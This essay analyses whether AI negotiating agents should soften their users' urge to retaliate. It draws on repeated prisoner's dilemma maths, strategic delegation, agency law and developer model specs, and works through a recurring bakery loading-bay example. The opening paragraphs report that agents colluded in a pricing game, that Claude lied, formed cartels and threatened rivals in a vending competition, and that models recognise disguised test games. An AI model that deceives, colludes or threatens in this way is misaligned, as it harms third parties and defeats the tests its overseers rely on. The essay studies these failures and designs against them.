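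Agents can also avoid conflict with each other while harming others, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did by colluding. A cartel like this could pass a test that measured only hostility between the agents. Anderson describes a tension in training between avoiding conflict and avoiding collusion. In one case, after training meant to help it resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the vending machine competition. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

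Models may also recognise the game used in a test. When Willis and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a trade negotiation or a similar situation, the models still wrote strategies based on game theory. An agent might follow a textbook strategy in a simple test but react quite differently to a real dispute, such as one over a blocked loading bay. Using several different-looking tasks and hiding the payoffs would help.

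Another weakness of testing a group of copies of one model is that they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all adopted the same strategy and defected together. In a third, agents competing for a limited queue sent it 2.4 million requests in a single run, and only 117 got through. This could happen without any agent retaliating. Different models might avoid acting all at once but misunderstand one another more often, so a test on copies could overstate or understate the risk of escalation in a mixed group.

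The scoring can also introduce errors. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude models to judge whether an agent had consented to interference and whether a statement was invented, and did not check those judgments against human ones. Logs of what agents did are more reliable evidence where they exist. For judgments about tone or intent, people should score a sample of the same messages without knowing which instructions the agents had.

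Finally, an agent can acquire its user's reactions without a written instruction to retaliate. An agent trained on Ruth's old messages might have picked up her impatience, her favourite threats and her habit of forgiving people within days, none of which appear in the instruction "answer in kind". Its designer would have to run the test on that agent. The closest thing to a no-retaliation baseline would be a version trained on the same messages with the quarrels removed.

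## Deciding whether to soften a user's retaliation

Suppose a test shows that a group of agents escalates because their users want retaliation. The designer could make every agent milder, but the agents work for those users, who may have good reasons for wanting it. The designer needs to know what the users would lose before softening the agents.

### Retaliation as a deterrent

People who expect retaliation may behave better, and then nobody has to retaliate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of permanent defection keeps a self-interested player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperating if d, the probability of another round, is at least 0.5. (The calculation is the same if d is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one.) For other payoffs, the player compares a single gain of T − R with a loss of R − P in every later round. All the later rounds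 together count for d + d² + d³ + …, or d ÷ (1 − d), rounds today, so the threat works if

T − R ≤ (R − P) × d ÷ (1 − d)

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Ruth and Tomas will probably share the loading bay for years, so d is close to 1 and a threat can work. A used-car buyer may never meet the seller again. In that case d is close to 0, and the seller's retaliation cannot deter the buyer unless other sellers hear about it.

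Permanent defection is harsher than most situations require. Suppose both players return to cooperation after n rounds of mutual defection. Because T − R and R − P are both 2 in the bakeries' game, the threat works if d + d² + … + dⁿ is at least 1, so two rounds of punishment are enough when d is 0.62 or more. Permanent defection also makes mistakes more harmful. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, two agents that follow grim will more likely than not have stopped cooperating for good within 35 rounds. An agent that returns to cooperation would therefore serve an unforgiving user better if that user cares only about deterrence.

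A threat cannot deter people who don't know about it. When Ruth's agent withdrew the slot without explanation, Tomas's agent had no way to learn what to avoid. Likewise, if a developer quietly makes one agent milder, that agent's user loses little deterrence at first, because others still expect the agent to retaliate. If the developer publicly promised that none of its agents would ever retaliate, all of its customers would lose the deterrent at once.

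Threats can also support bad arrangements. If players are patient enough, threats can sustain almost any outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself. That includes taking fair turns at the bay, but also Ruth having the six o'clock slot nine days in ten because Tomas is afraid to ask for more. Sellers can also use threats to keep prices high.

### Sending a tougher agent than oneself

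Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make a threat believable by handing the decision to someone known for carrying threats out. Economists call this strategic delegation. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, analyses it for competing companies whose owners decide how to reward their managers before the managers compete. When the managers choose how much to produce, owners who want only profit do best by rewarding managers for sales as well as profit, because a manager who is keen to sell makes the rival cut back.

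Suppose Ruth and Tomas sell boxes of pastries to the same hotels. A box costs $3 to make and sells for $15, less $1 for every hundred boxes the two bakeries produce that week. Each owner has an agent that decides how many boxes to bake. An ordinary agent maximises profit, while a tough one also gets credit for sales and so behaves as if a box cost only $0.60. If each agent knows which kind the other is, the weekly profits are as follows, with Ruth's first.

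| | Tomas sends an ordinary agent | Tomas sends a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth sends an ordinary agent** | $1,600, $1,600 | $1,024, $1,792 |
| **Ruth sends a tough agent** | $1,792, $1,024 | $1,152, $1,152 |

Whatever Tomas does, Ruth earns more with a tough agent, and the same is true for him. They end up with $1,152 each when they could have had $1,600. Each owner therefore has a reason to want more toughness than is good for the two of them. (The hotels benefit, because the price of a box falls from $7 to $5.40.)

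Toughness helps in this example because the other side backs down. For every extra box Ruth's agent bakes, Tomas's agent bakes half a box less, so its k is −0.5. Fershtman and Judd found the reverse when managers compete on price. A rival usually answers a low price with a low price, so k is positive. An owner then gains from a manager who keeps prices higher than the owner would.

The same distinction matters for hostility. Suppose both bakery agents have a baseline of 1 and the designer cuts Ruth's k from 1.2 to 0.7. If Tomas's agent has a k of 0.7, the hostility Ruth faces from it falls from 10.6 to 3.3. If its k is −0.7, that hostility rises, but only from 0.16 to 0.20. These figures understate the value of deterrence because they leave out provocations that Tomas avoids because he expects retaliation. They still suggest that a user should find out how the other side reacts before asking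 for a tougher agent.

Strategic delegation also requires the other side to know what kind of agent it is facing. Ruth can tell Tomas that her agent is ruthless, but anyone can say that, and he usually can't inspect her instructions. If he doesn't believe her, his agent has no reason to back down in advance.

In at least one real market, users would have lost very little by accepting a milder agent. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's book swap among 201 employees. The researchers told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to look out for everyone as well. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas moving an agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus helped about six times as much. But a book swap among colleagues gives people few reasons to retaliate, and a supplier that faces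 repeated bad faith might lose much more with a mild agent.

### Loyalty and the user's right to decide

Ruth may also object that how she treats her neighbours is her own business. If her agent holds back without telling her, someone at a software company has replaced her judgement with their own.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that companies that develop or deploy agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, especially in high-stakes areas such as finance and health care. The companies would have to act in users' best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. The main concern is commercial steering. Amazon, for example, does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. They think disclosure alone would not be enough, partly because a user may never see the options that an agent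 passed over. Softening creates a similar difficulty, because Ruth sees only the complaint that her agent sends to the landlord and not the one it decides against sending.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) start from agency law, which governs human representatives and usually involves a principal, an agent and the third parties the agent deals with. They use it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, but do not want courts to treat software as a human agent. They find that computer science has no equivalent of agency law's duties on loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties in alignment. They also propose that AI agents explain themselves before acting as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent mistakes.

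Whether softening is disloyal depends on whom it benefits. An agent with a duty to serve Ruth's best interests does not have to do everything she wants. If it followed her wishes and retaliated until she lost the bay, it would have failed her interests. Softening that spares her this loss can be loyal. But if the developer softens her agent only to avoid complaints from Tomas, it puts its own interests ahead of hers, which the duty is supposed to prevent.

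Softening for the sake of the other tenants is harder to classify, since it may benefit neither Ruth nor the developer. Agency law handles such cases by limiting what an agent may do for a principal. In American law, agents must follow lawful instructions, but an instruction does not excuse an agent who wrongs a third party. Nobody can sue software, so the user or the company is likely to pay. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was held responsible for a price that its customer service software had promised against the airline's wishes.

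Ruth's right to decide covers many forms of retaliation. People may stop dealing with someone who has cheated them, refuse a favour or complain to a landlord without having to show that the benefits justify it. Some users may want an agent because they find it hard to stand up for themselves, and softening would hurt them more than it would hurt the people who push them around.

Softening retaliation could also hurt poorer users more than richer ones. According to Colliander, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give negotiating skills to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But she warned that the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources. A company that softened its free agents and let paying customers turn the softening off would widen that gap.

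### Harm to others, mistakes and second thoughts

The user's right to decide is weakest when retaliation harms people outside the dispute. Ruth can choose to pay a week of parking fees to teach Tomas a lesson, but she can't consent on behalf of the other tenants whose vans are stuck behind hers. Even if a threat deters Tomas, it has to prevent enough harm to outweigh the harm to those tenants.

Mistakes weaken the case for retaliation even if nobody else is affected. Suppose Ruth's agent handles 1,000 messages a month, and ten of them are real snubs. The agent recognises 95 per cent of real snubs but misreads 5 per cent of innocent messages as snubs. It will flag about 59 messages as snubs, of which nine or ten are real. If it retaliates against all of them, about five in six of its retaliations will hit innocent people. The share is this high because real snubs are rare, and it would be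 lower for an agent that dealt mostly with rude people.

Ruth wants to answer snubs, not punish people who are waiting for a flour supplier. Let g be how much she values answering a real snub, c how much she would regret punishing an innocent person, and p the probability that the snub is real. Retaliation serves her own preference only if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

p > c ÷ (c + g)

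If Ruth minds punishing an innocent person as much as letting a guilty one go unpunished, the agent should be more than 50 per cent sure of guilt before it retaliates. If she minds punishing an innocent person three times as much, it should be more than 75 per cent sure. In the example, the agent is only 16 per cent sure, so it should hold back in both cases. If Ruth tends to snap at anything that looks like a snub, the agent would be milder than she is, but it would carry out her preference better than an agent that copied her behaviour.

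Users may also disown a reaction that was not a mistake. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to think about this in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). People's manifest preferences show in their behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Harsanyi thought only true preferences should count.

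By this standard, Ruth's Sunday rule should override her Monday impulse to withdraw the slot, because the impulse depended on a false belief about Tomas. But someone who has been too timid to respond to years of bad treatment might, after calm reflection, want an agent that retaliates more. A designer who follows users' second thoughts only when those thoughts are milder is no longer following the users' true preferences.

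### Preferences for hurting someone

Harsanyi went further and excluded antisocial preferences, meaning those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they survive reflection. In his view, the moral reason to consider people's wishes is goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Ruth cannot oblige anyone to help her hurt Tomas out of ill will. The exclusion is also practical, because if malicious pleasure counted, a large enough crowd that enjoyed Tomas's troubles could justify any harm to him.

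It is unclear how much retaliation this rules out. If Ruth retaliates only to keep the slots fairly shared, she has no malice toward Tomas. If she thinks that people who break agreements deserve to suffer for it, she may call this justice, but Harsanyi might have called it resentment. A designer could ask her whether she would still want to complain to the landlord if Tomas apologised, paid for the parking and could never do it again. If she would, her reasons cannot be deterrence or compensation.

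In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the philosopher Robert Goodin defended filtering out such preferences before they influence a collective decision. He argued that people have preferences about their own preferences and may want others to disregard their meaner ones. Goodin distinguished this filter on inputs from a filter on outputs, such as a right that rules out certain decisions whatever people want. In an agent, an input filter would give less weight to Ruth's wish to hurt Tomas. An output filter would not change that weight but would stop the agent from blocking the bay.

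An input filter leaves designers to choose whose anger counts. A tenant who refuses to do the landlord any favours after a month without heating is retaliating, and so are customers who boycott a company. A developer could find ill will in both cases, or find it more readily in the tenant than in the landlord. OpenAI acknowledges a general version of this problem in *our approach to the model spec*. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

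Limits on actions are easier to defend, because nobody has to judge Ruth's motives to stop her agent from blocking a shared bay. Somebody still has to choose the forbidden actions, but users can read the list before they hand over a task. However, a dispute can still escalate through permitted steps. Withdrawing an offer, making a block booking and filing a complaint are each allowed, but together they put both vans in the street. To prevent this, the designer also has to limit how strongly agents react. The designer can justify that limit by testing how the group of agents behaves, without judging whether Ruth's anger is respectable.

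### What developers tell their models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. As models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms.

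When Ruth wants to retaliate, faithfulness to her intent favours doing it, but care for the people affected and the foreseeable consequences count against it. The Spec's new guidance on context means that her past conversations and the model's memories can count as evidence of what she wants, so an agent could adopt her habit of retaliating even if she never instructs it to. A company that has measured how strongly its agents react can foresee more of the consequences of retaliating.

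OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a new version, distinguished misaligned goals from harm that a model causes by simply following a user's instructions. When an agent retaliates because it is faithfully carrying out its user's wishes, the harm is of the second kind, so making the agent more obedient would not prevent it.

The Spec is also a weak guide to how agents behave now. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. Ruth's case is difficult because her instruction is lawful and her anger may be partly justified. A designer who builds on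 one of these models has to test how it behaves in such cases.

Anthropic discusses how to treat other parties more directly in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion if they prove adversarial. Anthropic also does not want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, which would favour Ruth's Sunday rule.

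This conditional courtesy is itself a mild reactive preference, with a k above zero. The suspicion that Anthropic permits in response to hostility is defensive rather than retaliatory, but defensive reactions can also escalate a dispute, as Tomas's block booking did.

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, that the company has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. According to Colliander, Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网 reports that a person familiar with the work said Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The company declined to comment.

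Anthropic has explored the idea of having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. Such a document would suit reactive preferences well. Ruth could write on Sunday that her agent may withdraw offers but may not cancel swaps she has already agreed to, and Tomas could see the same terms if she chose to show him. Frequent consultation would help the agent catch misunderstandings, but the agent would also be asking Ruth for instructions on Monday afternoon, when she is angriest.

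The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bar lawyers from using tactics whose only real purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone else. Hard bargaining is still allowed because it has another purpose. A similar rule for AI agents would let Ruth's agent withdraw a slot that she needs back, but not complain to the landlord simply to cause Tomas trouble. The rule still depends on purpose, so some of the difficulty of judging motives remains. But the agent only has to name something the tactic would achieve for its user, and a reviewer can check whether that reason is plausible.

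### Competition between developers

A developer that softens its agents may lose customers to one that does not. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect companies to compete to design, deploy and make money from agents, with demand depending partly on the agents' quality. Many users may regard toughness as part of that quality. In the pastry example, an owner who switched from an ordinary agent to a tough one would gain $192 a week against an ordinary opponent and $128 against a tough one, so owners would have a reason to switch however many others already had. One company's restraint would then shift sales of tough agents to its competitors without reducing the number of people who used them.

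The pressure may be weaker in practice. Toughness made little difference in the book swap, and warm agents did better overall in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition because they reached more deals. Customers may still choose a tough agent because they expect it to do better, particularly if they have just lost a negotiation. They may not learn otherwise from experience, since people with weaker agents in Anthropic's earlier market did not notice their worse deals.

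Mildness can be an advantage if others can recognise it. In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued that clients in a lawsuit can escape a prisoner's dilemma by choosing lawyers with a reputation for cooperation. Each client can hire such a lawyer on the understanding that the other side will do the same, and the lawyers have reason to cooperate because they want to protect their reputations. An AI company could similarly offer an agent that settles disputes calmly with other agents known to do so and reacts more firmly to the rest. The agent would need some way to verify what kind of agent it is dealing with, including whether the other agent's user has altered its instructions.

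Where reputation is not enough, competition is a reason for shared rules. If every agent in a market has the same limits, no company loses customers by respecting them, and no user has to worry about being the only one with a mild agent. According to Colliander, Anthropic's report on the book swap compares agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. Agents might need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. An examiner could measure how strongly they react at the same time.

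Legislators would have to consider agents' loyalty to their users when writing such rules. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. It would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would keep a list of trusted ones, and would bar an agent service from benefiting itself at its user's expense. As of August 2026, the draft's prospects in the Senate were uncertain. A law like this should make clear that a provider is not disloyal merely because it publicly limits retaliation to protect other people. Otherwise, companies that fear lawsuits might make their agents more ruthless than their customers want.

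Whoever runs the place where agents interact could act sooner. The bakeries' landlord could forbid all agents, whichever company made them, from cancelling a swap less than a day ahead. An agreement among developers would be riskier, since competition authorities may object when rivals agree to limit what their products do. A shared rule against responding to rivals' prices could also stop sellers from matching a price cut, which would hurt customers.

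### Criteria for a particular case

A designer can work through the following questions for each kind of retaliation that the agent could carry out.

1. **Who would bear the cost?** If it could seriously harm people other than the one who provoked the user, the agent should not do it.
2. **How likely is it that the provocation was real?** The agent should be surer than c ÷ (c + g). If it is not, it should ask the other side what happened.
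3. **Would the user stand by it the next day?** A rule the user wrote in advance is better evidence than an order given in anger. If there is no such rule and the matter can wait, the agent should ask again later.
4. **What would it deter?** If the parties will not meet again, or the other side will never learn the reason, softening costs the user little except satisfaction.
5. **How will the other agents respond?** If the group is close to the point where hostility keeps growing, the designer should reduce the reaction strength even for actions that are harmless alone.
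6. **Can anyone undo it?** The agent needs less certainty to withhold an offer for a day than to report someone to the authorities.

The developer should tell users about any limits on retaliation before they delegate a task, and the agent should keep a record of the reactions it held back. A user who thinks the limits are wrong can then object or choose a different agent.

These questions lead to different decisions in cases that may feel much the same to an angry user.

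| What the user wants | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a slot to a neighbour who has broken two agreements | Carry it out | The breach is certain, and the user is free to refuse |
| Withdraw an offer after three hours of silence | Ask first | The silence probably has an innocent cause |
| Cancel every agreed swap | Soften | It breaks the user's own promises and invites a stronger response |
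| Match a rival's price cut | Carry it out | The user protects her sales, and customers pay less |
| Brake sharply in front of a tailgater | Refuse | It could kill someone |

Cancelling the swaps is the least clear of these. If Tomas had taken the slots on purpose, doing nothing would teach him that taking them works. Ruth's agent could cancel one swap, tell him why and offer to restore it once he gives the slots back. That might deter him about as well as cancelling all the swaps.

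## Ways to soften retaliation and what each costs

Besides cancelling one swap instead of all of them, Ruth's agent could choose not to respond to some provocations, check whether a provocation was real before responding, or leave the punishment to the landlord. Each of these methods requires users to give something up and can fail in ways a designer can watch for.

### Forgiving some provocations

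An agent that plays *generous tit for tat* cooperates whenever the other side has just cooperated, and sometimes even when it has just defected. This breaks the run of alternating defections that traps two strict tit-for-tat players after a mistake. Let q be the chance that the agent forgives a defection. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, Molander set q close to the smaller of

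(2R − S − T) ÷ (R − S) and (R − P) ÷ (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these come to 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent should forgive about one defection in three.

The limit of 1/3 protects against occasional defection. A player who defects once against a cooperating agent gains 2 points, but can then expect to lose 3 × (1 − q) in the next round, because the agent may retaliate. The loss equals the gain when q is 1/3. The limit of 1/2 protects against constant defection. Someone who always defects averages

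(1 − q) × 1 + q × 5

which is 2.33 when q is 1/3. That is less than the 3 from steady cooperation, but constant defection pays once q exceeds 1/2. An agent that forgave 40 per cent of defections would be safe from constant defectors, but someone who defected every other round would average 3.1 against it.

In return, users lose much less to mistakes. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two agents that forgive a third of defections cooperate about 97 per cent of the time and average 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 under strict tit for tat. Forgiving a third of defections lowers the reaction strength from 1 to 2/3, so a mistake sets off only two further defections on average.

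In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a competition among 100 strategies in which the more successful ones spread. They drew 99 at random and added a near-copy of tit for tat that almost always repeated the other side's last move. Players that nearly always defected did best at first, then the near-copy of tit for tat overtook them. In the end, the strategy closest to forgiving a third of defections displaced all the others. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that in a simpler version with three strategies, generous players can take over from some starting mixtures if they do not forgive too much.

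Forgiveness lowers an agent's score when the other side always defects. A generous agent then averages only 0.67 a round, while strict tit for tat would get close to 1. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that forgiveness also fails when exploiters dominate the population or cooperation isn't valuable enough. Even a small drop in the value of cooperation can matter. Under the formula, if mutual cooperation were worth 2.6 instead of 3, the agent could safely forgive only about 8 per cent of defections.

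A designer should therefore check whether each counterpart defects more often after the agent has forgiven it. The agent should also forgive at random, because a counterpart that discovered a fixed schedule could defect only in rounds when the agent would not retaliate. *Tit for two tats*, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes as defecting only after its opponent defects twice in a row, has this weakness. An opponent that defects every other round averages 4 points a round against it and never faces retaliation.

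Generous tit for tat may not be the best way to recover from mistakes. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* reports that *win-stay, lose-shift* outperforms it. Under this rule, a player repeats a move that scored 5 or 3 and changes one that scored 1 or 0. After a mistake, two players using the rule both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. But a constant defector averages 3 against this strategy, the same as it would get by cooperating, and leaves the user with an average of 0.5. Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps exploiting anyone who always cooperates, which Ruth might not want her agent to do to an obliging neighbour.

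### Returning less than the harm received

A designer can also let the agent respond to every provocation but limit each response to a fraction of the harm received. Limiting only one side's responses can be enough to stop an escalation, because escalation depends on the product of the two sides' reaction strengths.

Suppose both bakery agents have a baseline of 1, and k is 1.2 for Ruth's and 1.1 for Tomas's. Their hostility never settles. The designer now caps Ruth's agent, which also stops it from showing hostility to someone who has done no harm. Tomas's agent keeps its rule.

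| Cap on Ruth's agent | Hostility it shows | Hostility Tomas's agent shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | keeps rising | keeps rising |
| 90% of the harm received | 90 | 100 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A cap just below the harm received achieves very little. At 90 per cent, the pair would settle in theory, but Tomas's agent would reach the maximum on a scale from 0 to 10 before then. The cap also has to be low enough to allow for overestimated harm, and lower still when there are more counterparts. Four agents that each returned 40 per cent of the harm they received from each of the others would still escalate.

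Ruth bears most of the visible burden, since her agent always receives more hostility than it returns. Her capped responses also deter Tomas somewhat less. Suppose Tomas gains $10 by taking a slot whose loss costs Ruth $15. To make this unprofitable, her agent's response has to cost him more than $10, so the cap must be above 67 per cent of her loss. It must also be below 91 per cent for the pair to settle, so a cap of 80 per cent meets both conditions. But if the slot is worth the same to both of them, no single response smaller than Ruth's loss can remove Tomas's gain. If his agent keeps taking slots of the same value after each capped response, the cap is probably too low.

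Zero-determinant strategies let one player fix a relationship between both players' scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortionate strategy gives its player the larger share of any gain above the payoff for mutual defection. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) explains that when cooperation breaks down, a generous strategy leaves its own player further below the payoff for mutual cooperation than the other player.

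A player who softens retaliation may still earn more overall. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people cooperated 67.7 per cent of the time with generous strategies but only 34.2 per cent with extortionate ones, with 30 people in each group. The generous strategies earned over 18 per cent more. Cooperation with them also rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Both kinds of strategy gave people a similar financial incentive to cooperate, so the difference probably reflects how people felt about their treatment. An AI agent might not respond the same way. The strategies also differ from a simple cap on retaliation, so the experiment supports milder responses in general rather than a cap at any particular level.

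### Checking before retaliating

Ruth's agent could have asked Tomas's why it was taking so long. In the earlier example, about 59 of the agent's 1,000 monthly messages looked like snubs, but only 16 per cent of those really were. If the agent waited for a second, equally accurate signal before responding, it would respond to about nine real snubs and two or three innocent messages, so 78 per cent of the messages it responded to would be real snubs. That is enough certainty to respond even if Ruth minds punishing an innocent person three times as much as letting a guilty one go. But the agent would miss about one real snub a month instead of one every two months.

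This calculation works only if the two signals fail independently. If the same model read the same message again, it would mostly repeat its first mistake. An answer from Tomas's agent, a late delivery notice, or a check on whether that agent has gone quiet with everyone would each provide new evidence.

The cost is a slower defence. Let p be the chance that the provocation is real, c the cost of punishing an innocent party and D the extra harm that a real aggressor could do during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile if

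p × D < (1 − p) × c

When p is 16 per cent, the agent should check first unless the delay could do more than about five times the harm of a mistaken retaliation. It can often reduce D, the harm from delay, by taking a small step that it can undo. Tomas's agent could have reserved one spare slot while it asked what was wrong, instead of booking every early slot for two weeks.

An agent can also check whether a counterpart defects more often than accidents would explain. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a strategy called Longterm TFT, which counts the other side's defections after its own cooperative moves, subtracts the number expected from noise, and divides the result by the standard deviation (or by 1, if that is larger). With a 5 per cent error rate and 100 cooperative moves, the expected number of accidental defections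 is five, with a standard deviation of about two. Seven defections would be unremarkable, but ten would be more than two standard deviations above the expected number.

If the agent retaliates above two standard deviations, a stranger who always defects can do so three times unpunished. A neighbour who had defected five times in 100 moves and then turned hostile could defect five times in a row, so a good record gives a counterpart more time to exploit the agent. A careful exploiter could also stay just below the threshold. The paper's evaluation assumes the player knows the error rate in advance, but a designer would have to estimate it from logs. The checks are too lenient if a counterpart's unexplained defections cluster just below the threshold, or if the user's losses during waiting periods keep growing.

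### Messages, human decisions and go-betweens

Messages can make an agent more forgiving even if nobody changes its instructions. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) had language models with different personas play a game in which moves sometimes went wrong. Without messages, a persona labelled "neu" played much like a harsh version of tit for tat. When it could exchange messages, its chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent. If that chance were the same every round, the average wait would fall from about 11 rounds to between four and five.

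The messages seem to have helped because partners knew what to expect and could treat an odd defection as an accident. Payoffs rose in pairs that communicated honestly. Another persona, "dec", played much like a constant defector whether or not it could send messages. A designer should compare what each counterpart announces with what it then does, and stop giving weight to announcements that turn out to be false.

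Agents could declare their goals before a dispute begins, since understanding one another's tasks calmed some of the Claude agents in the software conflict. But a declaration can weaken a user's bargaining position. If Tomas's agent reveals that he cannot manage without the six o'clock slot, Ruth's agent can charge him more for it. Tomas's agent could instead say only that it is waiting for a third party and will answer by five.

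A truce can stop further harm until the users settle the dispute, but referring disputes to people takes up their time and attention. Ruth would probably stop reading carefully if her agent sent her 59 suspected snubs a month, but she might manage the 11 or 12 that passed a second check. If she approves every request within seconds, her review no longer works as a safeguard.

A neutral AI go-between could do some of this work. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested one with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately after they made a deal. It invited them to share private information, then drafted a new agreement that replaced the old one only if both accepted.

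Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one neither did. Participants who had the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it. They also thought the agreement was fairer (5.55 against 4.84). The go-between left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms that people had forgotten, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

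These negotiators already had a deal and were not fighting, which may have made them more willing to confide in a go-between. A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it until the price is fixed, because the seller could use it to raise the price. In an ongoing dispute over the loading bay, Tomas's secrets could still hurt him, so the bakeries might need to agree on a truce and a fallback schedule before confiding in anyone. Yang and Nyarko also note that they ran a single scenario with modest stakes, and that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention participants received in an interview.

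Earlier negotiation software had less success. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study in which 163 pairs reached inefficient agreements. Of these, 52 pairs entered a stage for improving their agreements, and 21 succeeded. That software had the two sides negotiate again, whereas the new go-between wrote the proposal for them. A go-between could still leak what it learns or favour the company that runs it. Warning signs include one side repeatedly rejecting its proposals, or the other side's offers beginning to reflect information only the go-between had.

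### Making threats harmless to carry out

The methods described so far make an agent retaliate less. Another method might keep its threats as strong but replace the harm they would do with something less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, and may leave some better off, whatever strategies the agents would have used.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that want the same desert. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. By default both raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, they go to war.

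The countries agree on new instructions. Their representatives must send only the leaders, not the armies, but must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives act on | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
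| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands with the same caution, but a clash now harms the countries far less than a war would. In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash in one case out of 16. Each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries could see that the new instructions were better without knowing this figure or agreeing on who deserved the desert.

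The arrangement works only if both countries adopt it and each makes its instruction depend on the other's. Otherwise, one country could keep its army, getting 5 and leaving the other with −5. The representatives must also be able to see each other's instructions and must be bound by their own. Oesterheld and Conitzer further assume that representatives ignore options that are always worse and play games with the same structure in the same way. Two bakery agents built by different companies would rarely meet all these conditions today.

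A *surrogate goal* is something an agent is made to care about so that threats target it instead of what its user values. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can have his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing. This requires Alice to believe that the agent really cares about the burning. Even then, she might still threaten the advertisements, because both threats work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertising threat, but this might change how it behaves towards people who have never heard of surrogate goals.

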